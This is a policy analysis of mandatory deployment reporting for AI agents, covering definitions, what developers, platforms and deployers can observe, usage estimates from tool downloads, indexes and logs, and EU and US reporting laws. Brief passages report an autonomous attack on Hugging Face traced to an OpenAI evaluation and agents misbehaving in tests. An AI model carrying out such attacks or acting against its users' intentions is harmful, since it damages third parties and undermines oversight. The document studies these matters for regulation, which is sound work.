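# Mandatory reporting of deployment data for agentic AI systems

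## What deployment data is and what regulators would use it for

Mandatory reporting of deployment data requires companies to tell a public authority, at regular intervals, how they use AI agents. An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. Deployment data is information on how many agents are in use, where, by whom, for what, with what permissions and under what supervision. A deployment report is the periodic filing in which a company gives this information to a regulator.

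Public authorities mostly lack such data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers, researchers and governments lack an understanding of how people use agents and for which consequential tasks. Even a company that trains the underlying models has only a partial view. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, yet opens by acknowledging that little is known about real-world use. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines technical ways to get it, such as identifiers on an agent's outputs and logs of its activity. Deployment reports are a simpler way, since the company does the counting and sends in the totals.

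Definitions of an agent differ, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows, and a statute would have to choose one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research and audits for Congress, avoids drawing a hard line. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes agentic AI as building on generative AI, with systems that not only produce content but also make and adjust plans when the user has not specified the actions a goal requires. Such a system collects data from its surroundings, processes them and acts. GAO's example is customer service, where a chatbot can answer a question about an order and an agent can work with other software to process a return. *Through the Chat Window and into the Real World* (2024), a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals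 and environment are, and the more it plans independently and acts directly. Anthropic used a simpler test that is easier to use for counting. It treated any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, because tool use leaves records that a company can count.

### One run of a booking agent

A fictional travel company offers its customers a booking agent. One customer asks for two seats from Manchester to Lisbon on 12 March, returning on the 16th, with a hotel near the centre, for no more than £900. The request starts a run, which is a single task from the instruction until the agent stops working on it.

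The agent's software sends the request to a large language model, together with the fictional company's standing rules and a list of the tools the agent may use. The model cannot search for flights itself, so it returns text that names the flight search tool and gives the route, Manchester to Lisbon, and the dates. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, runs the search and passes the results back in a second call to the model. The model then requests a hotel search, a hold on two seats and a room reservation. The total is £840. The company's rules allow the agent to pay up to £1,000 without asking an employee, so it charges the customer's card, emails the itinerary and stops.

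The run contained six actions, where an action is one use of a tool by an agent to read or change something outside the model. The two searches only read information, while the hold, the reservation, the payment and the email each changed something. The run also contained seven model calls, one before each action and one to close the task. Stein reserves the word "action" for tools that modify the outside world and classes searches as "perception", and a regulator worried about harm would also want the form to list the two kinds separately. It also matters whether an action can be undone. The hold on the seats lapses if nobody pays, but Anthropic's example of an action that nobody can undo is an email to a customer.

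The list of tools doesn't show the £1,000 limit. As Stein points out, an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, and the tools determine only what it could do. If the fictional company lowers its limit to £500, the same model with the same tools must wait for an employee to approve the payment. The autonomy level is therefore a separate piece of deployment data. It describes, on a stated scale, how far an agent may act before a person must approve. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a forum of four UK regulators, sets out five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The booking agent would be an operator, which completes a bounded task once a person has authorised it.

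A single instruction can set several agents going. In a travel system described in the DRCF paper, a supervisor agent waits for accommodation-booking agents to finish before it hands work to flight-booking agents. An agent's permissions can also be hard to infer from a list of its tools. OpenAI's Operator, the opening example in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in an ordinary web browser. A regulator could work out roughly what an agent may do from a tool that can only reserve hotel rooms, but would learn very little from knowing that the agent has a browser.

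### What each company can see

Three companies took part in the fictional run. The developer trained the model the agent runs on. The platform supplied the software or hosting that others use to build and run agents. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its task and permissions. One company may fill two of these roles. The terms also vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "user" for the party that the EU AI Act calls the deployer, and "deployer" for a firm between the developer and the user that adapts the model.

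The developer receives all seven model calls and stores them against an account. Because a call carries the model's request for a tool, and the next call usually carries the result, the developer can infer much of what the agent is doing. Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls this way. But it could not reliably join separate requests into a session, so a developer in its position could not reliably tell that the seven calls in the fictional run belonged together. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit from a computer security perspective: the company that hosts a model observes what crosses its own interface, but not the tools, the surrounding software or the external actions.

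What each company can see depends largely on who hosts what. Anthropic can follow complete sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, because it is both the developer and the platform. An independent platform that hosts the scaffolding would hold a record of the calls in order, the tools' replies and any pauses for approval. A platform that only sells software for deployers to run on their own machines may hold none of these records.

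The table shows the division for the fictional run, on the assumption that the platform hosts the scaffolding.

| | Developer | Platform | Deployer (the fictional travel company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | All seven, but not joined into one run | All seven, in order | All seven, if it keeps or requests the records |
| Tool calls | The request, and any result sent back to the model | Requests and replies | Requests, replies and effects in its own systems |
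| Purpose | A guess from the text | The agent's settings and instructions | Known at first hand |
| Outcome | Mostly unknown | Whether a tool returned an error | Booking, refund or complaint |

The deployer has the most complete information, but it may not know about weaknesses that the developer found in the model. Reed and colleagues conclude that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a similar split under the EU AI Act, with technical expertise concentrated among model providers and knowledge of the deployment setting among downstream firms.

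A 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how hard an incident can be to trace when two companies each hold part of the evidence. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalies in the evaluation that had produced it. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. From a periodic report, a regulator could have learned beforehand that OpenAI was running agents of this kind and at what scale, provided the reporting duty covered internal deployment. This is a developer's use of its own agents inside the company, including models not yet released, and Chan and colleagues count it as deployment. A periodic report would not have helped identify the source any faster, because that takes logs and quick contact between companies.

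### What a deployment report is not

An incident report describes one harmful or nearly harmful event after it happens. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file such reports, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of this reporting. If the fictional booking agent charged a hundred customers twice, that might call for an incident report, but no incident report would cover the many thousands of runs that ended well.

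Pre-release tests measure what a model can do before customers have it. Chan and colleagues object that these tests do not account for deployers and users later training the model further, connecting it to outside tools or wrapping it in software that makes it better at pursuing goals. The developer in the fictional case could have tested its model carefully and never learned that a travel company would let the model spend £1,000 unsupervised.

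A register of products lists what is on the market and what each product is for, but not how much each one is used. The booking agent would have the same entry whether it made ten bookings a year or a million. The stated purpose is also a weak guide to how a product is used. Gardhouse and colleagues note that classification as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends partly on intended use, which is difficult to pin down in advance for a general-purpose agent.

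Deployment reports are compiled from logs, so people confuse the two. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) distinguishes this duty from the reporting of serious incidents. The fictional run might produce thirteen log entries, one for each model call and each action, and these would include the customer's name and travel dates. The run would add one to the deployment report's count of runs and six to its count of actions, and the company would not report the name. An investigator would still need the log to find out why the agent chose a particular hotel.

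### Exposure

Suppose two delivery firms each have ten crashes in a year, but one firm's vans drove one million miles and the other's drove ten million. The first firm crashed ten times as often per mile, which the crash counts alone don't show. Miles driven are a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. For agents, exposure might be measured in runs or actions, and the incident rate is the number of incidents divided by that exposure.

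Deployment reports and incident reports are more useful together. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and appear only after release, and they propose incident reporting, modelled on healthcare and transport, as a practical remedy. The argument is sound, but without deployment data, incident reports cannot show whether a technology has become more dangerous or is just being used more.

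### The decisions the data would serve

Every field on a form takes time to fill in, so a field is justified only if the answer could change a decision. The same test applies to how often companies must file. There is a good case for collecting deployment data to inform five decisions.

A regulator with few inspectors has to choose where to inspect first, and it would look for agents that can take consequential actions with little supervision. It would inspect a bank whose agent moves customers' savings before the fictional travel company, and the travel company before a firm whose agent only drafts replies. Stein tracked tools for financial transactions as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, but public tool listings do not identify the deployer or its approval rules. Averages will not help much either. Anthropic found that most of the actions in its sample were low-risk,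 but warned that such averages can hide deployments at the extremes, which an inspector would most want to find.

Regulators would also have to decide whether to step in when reported harm rises, which depends on whether harm is rising faster than use. If wrong bookings at the fictional company rise by half while runs triple, wrong bookings per run have halved, so each run has become safer. If the number of runs has stayed level, the regulator has reason to ask what changed.

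Regulators would also want to know which sectors depend on a single model. An alignment failure in a widely used model, meaning a tendency to act against its users' intentions, spreads to every agent built on it. Stein warns that one bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems. Some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations rely on a few language models. Extending this monitoring to agents would require deployment reports to name the model behind each agent. Ten travel companies' booking agents may have different brands but run on the same model, and customers would be unable to tell.

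An authority deciding whether to order the recall of a defective model or tool also needs a recent count of the users the recall would affect. The developer can count accounts, but the fictional travel company is one account that serves perhaps 40,000 customers. When deployers download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer may have no account to count. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents built on such models from their tracing method for that reason, and a deployer's own report may be the only record of them that a regulator could obtain.

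Finally, a government could use deployment data to find out whether a rule worked. Suppose a new rule requires companies to have a person approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic argues against such requirements, saying they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its data, experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. However, the company has an interest in the answer, and its evidence comes from a programming tool, where mistakes are easier to catch than in a payment system. A regulator could test this claim by comparing the share of runs with human approval and the rate of incidents before and after the rule. This is possible only if companies started filing the same figures, in the same form, before the new rule took effect.

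## What is known about the use of AI agents, and how far it can be trusted

Nobody keeps a public count of AI agents, so estimates of their use come from other records, such as downloads of the tools that agents use, product documentation, developers' logs and survey answers. These estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Downloads of agent tools

Stein assembled the largest known dataset on agents by collecting tools that agents can use. Most large developers let their agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. A programmer who wants agents to use a calendar or a payment service writes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools for using it. Many programmers publish these servers, so an outsider can gather and sort them. Stein found 73,338 candidate servers on GitHub,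 a code-sharing site, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, projects that no other user had starred, and entries that were only documentation left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, then sorted the tools into perception tools, action tools and reasoning tools (which only analyse data). It also separated servers that give access to a confined environment, such as one company's booking system, from those that give access to a general one, such as a web browser. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the model's labels for perception, reasoning and action. Six people checked the labels for confined and general environments and agreed with 72%, so the figures on action tools are more reliable than those on environments.

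The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Over the 16 months from November 2024, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

The UK AI Security Institute's web pages give different starting points for the rise. A chart caption in Stein's blog post gives 24%, while Stein's abstract page and the full paper give 27%. Other figures in the blog post also differ slightly from those in the paper, which suggests that the post used an earlier version of the data. The paper's 27% is the better figure to cite, though the rise is large either way. The paper is also inconsistent about the US share of downloads, which is about 50% in the results and 57% in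 the conclusion.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A programmer at the fictional travel company may install a hotel-booking server once, adding one download, and the booking agent may then use that copy for 40,000 customers. A programmer elsewhere who installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine every working day adds about 250 downloads a year without booking any rooms. The counts also miss copies downloaded from private mirrors and tools that suppliers host remotely, including many of the ready-made connectors for chatbots. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, have download figures. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which are in routine production use.

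The 65% figure needs careful interpretation because the download data cover servers, not individual tools. Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a hotel server offered two search tools and six tools that change bookings, each installation would count as two uses of perception tools and six of action tools, even if the agent only ever searched. The 65% therefore reflects what agents could do with the packages people install, not the share of tool calls in which they act.

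The lists of tools also come from only two dates, 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server that added a payment tool in the summer of 2025 is therefore counted as having had one from the start. If many servers added action tools as they matured, the early share is too high and the real rise was steeper. Despite these problems, the general shift from reading towards acting is probably real.

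Stein checked the download data against one independent source, Smithery, which records uses of the servers it makes available, including remotely hosted ones. Software and IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data overrepresent programmers. The geographical figures are even less reliable, because they are based on the internet addresses of machines that downloaded 528 servers from a single registry, whose users are mainly Western.

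The stakes of an agent's work matter more to a regulator than its location. Stein estimated these stakes from a US Department of Labor survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation, and gave each tool the score of the occupation it supports. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, but finance has more high-stakes tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The method is rough. For example, a medical tool that only processes images still scores highly because doctors make serious decisions. The method also misses the private tools that banks and hospitals build for themselves, which may well be the most consequential.

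Tool counts will probably become less useful. General-purpose tools such as browsers, which reveal little about what an agent does, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular sectors if this trend continues, and to stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

### What companies disclose

Products are easier to list than tools, and their makers publish documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 general-purpose agents that were on the market by the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and, where they could, demonstration accounts,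 but they did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four developers made substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the fields, about 17%. The gaps were much worse on safety, with 135 of 240 fields empty. These fields, eight for each agent, cover matters such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. Enterprise platforms had 66% of their safety fields empty, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release of February 2026, instead gives 198 empty fields overall and says browser agents had the most safety gaps, at 64%. The paper's figures are preferable because it prints the counts behind its percentages, and they add up.

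An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information. A developer may have run thorough safety tests and kept the results private, or may have run none. So the index measures openness, and a reader can't use it to rank the agents by safety.

The index also contains no count of users or runs. To qualify, an agent needed one sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Staufer and colleagues recorded the purposes that developers advertise, which may differ from what customers do with the products. They found research and summarising in 12 products and automating business workflows in 11. The index also leaves out internal and specialised agents. The fictional booking agent would not appear in it, although the platform that hosts the agent might.

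The entries on autonomy come closest to what a regulator would need. Staufer and colleagues used a five-level scale, on which the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. Many enterprise agents operate at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, although companies control them closely during design. But these levels describe what a product allows. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, agents need approval for their actions by default but can run without it in automatic background workflows. No public source shows how many HubSpot customers have set up their agents that way.

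The companies that train the models disclose even less about use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Five indicators concern usage data: the channels through which a developer can see usage, the amount of usage, its purposes, its geography, and the developer's policy on keeping and deleting data. Developers averaged 25% on these five. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned all five points, IBM four and Anthropic three. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Midjourney and OpenAI earned one each. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI earned none.

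Writer received full marks even though Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The scoring rules probably explain this, because a developer could earn a point by stating that it lacked the information and naming the party that held it. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much those deployers use their models and for what purposes. A company can therefore score highly by explaining clearly why it doesn't have the data. If a law required reports only from developers, some of them would also answer that they don't have it.

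The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. A simpler sign of the trend is that only seven companies submitted reports on themselves in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. The index also treats each model as a whole, so even full disclosure would not have separated agent use from ordinary chat.

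### Developers' own logs

Several companies have published analyses of how people use their products. Stein compared the results, and the table shows the share of use that each study attributed to computer and mathematical occupations. OpenRouter is a marketplace that connects software to many developers' models, and an API lets other companies' software call a model.

| Product | Period | What the study counted | Computer and mathematical share |
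|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot (Microsoft) | January to September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | May 2024 to June 2025 | Chatbot use | 36.6% |
| Claude.ai (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | November 2025 | API use | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter | May to November 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | July to October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |
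| Public agent tools (Stein) | November 2024 to February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |

Much of the spread from 6.5% to 92% comes from differences in method. The studies of Bing Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude.ai covered chatbots that could search or analyse but not act. Microsoft's method spread general activities, such as gathering information, over many occupations, which lowered the share of any single occupation. OpenRouter's figure is in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes. A long programming task uses far more tokens than a question about flights, so counting tokens gives programming more weight than counting tasks would. Averaging these columns would not give a valid estimate for agents in general.

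Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers what agents do and how people supervise them. One measure is the length of a turn in Claude Code, which is how long the agent works before it stops. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, while the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A regulator that asked only for the median would have missed this increase.

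The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this was because the user base changed, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Users may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the longest turns became shorter without any individual user giving the agent less freedom.

The same effect could distort figures on supervision. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. If experienced users ran 1,000 sessions at 40% and newcomers then added 1,000 at 20%, the overall share would drop to 30%. Supervision would seem to have tightened, although nobody had changed their habits. A deployment report would need to separate new users from established ones, or at least state how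 many of each there are.

In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, which is fewer than two sessions per person in seven months. Anthropic also says users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so these sessions can only be a small sample of the total. They can show what kinds of work people do, but not how many runs took place.

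Within their limits, these are probably the most accurate data on agents, because they come from logs of events rather than from people's impressions, as survey data do. But the company decides what to publish, and outsiders can't check it. Companies can also stop publishing. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. That example concerns training rather than use, but nothing obliges a developer to repeat a usage study either.

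### Surveys

Surveys can reach deployers directly, including those whose agents run on private tools, but Stein points out that they often do not distinguish agents from language models in general. Official business surveys can have the same problem. When the US Census Bureau began asking companies about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in 2023, the question listed virtual agents as one example of AI, next to machine learning and voice recognition. A shop with a simple chatbot and the fictional travel company with its booking agent would both have answered yes. Official surveys like this one have a sample that represents businesses in general, which commercial surveys often lack, so adding a separate question about agents would improve the data at little expense. The answers still wouldn't show how many runs each company's agents complete.

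Commercial surveys often measure the use of agents in broad categories. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "At least experimenting" covers everything from one employee's trial to an agent that handles every refund. Staufer and colleagues also caution that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

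A survey of practitioners that Stein cites gives a much lower figure. Of 306 people who work on agents, 86 (28%) had agents in deployment, even though this group might be expected to report a higher share than companies at large. The most likely reason for the gap is the surveys' wording, since a company can experiment for a long time without deploying anything. The samples also differ, because McKinsey's respondents answered for their organisations and the practitioners described their own work. Neither percentage estimates the share of companies that run agents.

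Surveys of public bodies can give different results for the same reasons. Suppose that, of 100 city councils, 60 have tried an agent and 20 rely on one every week. A question about "use or piloting" will produce a figure of 60%, and a question about "routine use" will produce 20%. If the second survey goes only to large councils with their own software teams, its figure may be higher than 20%. Readers need to know the exact question and who was invited to answer before comparing two such results.

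Respondents may also not know the answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, observes that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software. This brings agents to non-technical staff by default. A manager could therefore truthfully say that the company had never decided to deploy an agent, even if half the staff were using one.

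Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives from businesses such as insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, but did not run a survey. They thank ten of the representatives by name. By mid-2026 they saw two main patterns. Companies used agents internally where a person or a program could check the output, as with computer code, and gave agents that dealt with customers narrow tasks and strict limits. This fits the survey of practitioners, in which 68% typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person stepped in.

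Both accounts suggest that many organisations give agents less autonomy than the most autonomous products would allow. The evidence is thin, though, because interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and companies willing to discuss their practice with researchers may be more careful than others. Reid and colleagues also note that consumers can adopt highly autonomous agents without anyone else's approval.

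### The proposal for an agentic census

In *The Invisible Economy*, Chopra (2025), a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposes to fill these gaps with an "agentic census". He points out that official statistics can count the software engineers in North Carolina but not the coding agents that work alongside them. The census would identify agents, catalogue what they can do and track how their work overlaps with human skills. Researchers would then use the data in computer simulations of millions of people to see how a change in one industry might spread to local shops, housing and other jobs.

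Chopra's main argument for public data is that, without it, only the companies that build agents will be able to see economic disruption coming. Most developers do publish little, which partly supports the argument, but it overstates what developers know. IBM and Writer say they lack usage information from their own customers, and no company has the full picture.

The proposal is also at an early stage. As a demonstration, Chopra offers Project Iceberg, which estimates that automation could affect 116,000 workers and $12.8 billion of economic activity in North Carolina. This is an estimate of what agents might do, not a count of agents in use. Agents are harder to count than people because they have no address and it is unclear what counts as one agent. If the fictional booking agent serves 300 customers at once, a census could record one agent or 300, and Chopra does not say which. The proposal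 also does not settle who would have to answer the questions.

The table lists what a regulator would still not learn from the sources in this section. It also covers incident databases, which collect reports of harm.

| Information | Closest existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents in use | McKinsey's survey of companies | Any number beyond "at least experimenting" |
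| Number of runs and actions | Download counts from Stein | Everything that happens after installation |
| Deployers and their sectors | The survey of 306 practitioners | A full list, or a representative sample, of deployers |
| Permissions and spending limits | Autonomy ranges for 30 products from Staufer and colleagues | The settings that each deployer chooses |
| How often people approve or interrupt | Anthropic's study of Claude Code | Comparable figures for other companies' agents |
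| Internal deployment by developers | Anthropic's analysis of its own staff's use of Claude Code | Other developers, and models not yet released |
| Agents on private tools or downloaded models | Scattered answers in surveys and interviews | Any systematic count |
| Harm per run | Incident databases | The number of runs in which no harm occurred |

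## What current laws and proposed bills require companies to report

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States requires companies to report how many agents they run, how many tasks those agents complete or what they may do without approval. The reports these laws do require are mostly about model risks, incidents and products on sale. Two bills in the US Congress come closer. One would encourage organisations to keep a list of their agents, and the other would provide for collecting statistics on how people use AI, but most companies could decline to take part in either.

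### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its reporting duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control.

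Before a provider sells a system for one of the listed purposes, it must usually register the system in an EU database. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, its market status and the member states where customers can get it. The entry does not include the number of customers or runs. Public authorities must also register their own use of such a system, so the database will identify some deployers. A private bank that uses one to score loan applicants does not have to register its use.

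The closest requirement in EU law to reporting deployment data is post-market monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers give them. Providers keep the results, but an authority can demand the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. An authority could use these records to reconstruct how one company used one system, but it would not receive comparable figures from every company.

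Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article does not require providers to report how often the system ran without trouble.

Most of these duties have not taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

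The fictional travel company would have nothing to file under these rules even in 2028. Its agent can spend £1,000 without approval, but booking holidays is not one of the listed purposes. If the company used an agent built on the same model to rank job applicants, that agent would probably count as high-risk, even if a person checked every ranking. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, so its filings would leave out many agents that have broad permissions but an ordinary purpose.

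Companies that train general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and how the company distributes it. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also notify the Commission and report serious incidents.

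The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include some deployment data, such as a model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. The drafters evidently thought reach affects risk, but the Act does not require developers to report these numbers regularly. The number of business users would also be a poor indicator of the number of agents.

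In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to report how each model with systemic risk has been used and how they expect it to be used, including to develop other models. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. This is the most promising existing source of European information on internal deployment, but the reports are descriptive, so two developers could describe very different amounts of use in similar words.

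### California and New York

The United States has no general federal duty to report deployment data from agentic AI systems. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that US law does not broadly require AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Rules written for other purposes cover some events. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. Often no rule applies when an agent misbehaves in a test and harms nobody outside the company.

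California's governor signed SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and issue a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

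Unlike most AI laws, SB 53 also covers internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and the law does not require them to include any figures. If a developer ran 100 agents in its research department in March and 10,000 in June, it could report both times only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, and the state would not learn of the increase.

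California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold conversations meant to meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law does not require operators to report the number of users or conversations, so a rise in referrals could reflect more distress, better detection or more customers. Companion chatbots are rarely agents, but the law shows that a legislature can require AI companies to report a yearly count.

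New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will therefore know which large developers operate there, but customers who deploy agents built on their models do not have to register.

### The federal inventory of AI uses

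The longest-running public count of AI deployments in the United States is the federal government's inventory of its own uses. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and later administrations kept the yearly inventory. Agencies report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the reporting rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the inventories from 2023 to 2025.

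In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Not all of this increase reflects wider use, because OMB clarified its reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025, and nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. The inventory also includes pilots and uses not yet deployed, which together made up nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies stated a stage.

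Tracking a use from year to year is even harder because some agencies give their entries no permanent identifier. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and could link just over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025, roughly half of the 2024 list. A deployment report would need a stable identifier for each agent from the first filing, or the same problem would appear within a year.

The definition of a risky use also changed. In 2024 agencies flagged AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 they flagged "high-impact" AI, which serves as the principal basis for an outcome. Among the matched entries, 32 lost their flag, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Someone who saw only the totals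 might think agencies had stopped using AI for those purposes.

Government agencies left out some of the required information about reducing risk for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. They were responding to White House instructions, so a regulator shouldn't expect private companies to complete a longer form without checks and penalties.

The inventory's unit is the "use case", which suits agents badly because one entry might cover a single assistant that drafts letters or a thousand agents that process benefit claims. Marking an entry as agentic would help officials find such systems, but they still would not know how many agents the agency runs or what those agents may do without approval.

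### The federal reporting rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or planned to do so within six months. Owners of the largest computing clusters would also have had to notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent these companies questions about training, security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

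The proposed rule rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to Brookings, President Trump revoked that order in his first AI-related action after returning to office in January 2025. The Commerce Department never made the rule final. The rule would have covered models under development and the computers that train them, so officials would still have known little about agents at work in other companies. Deployment reports become more useful the longer the data are collected, but a new president can end a reporting duty based on an executive order, while only Congress can repeal one set by statute.

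### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), revives the idea of regular reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties and dates the bill to June, but the printed text is dated 22 July.

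The bill applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Most periodic duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

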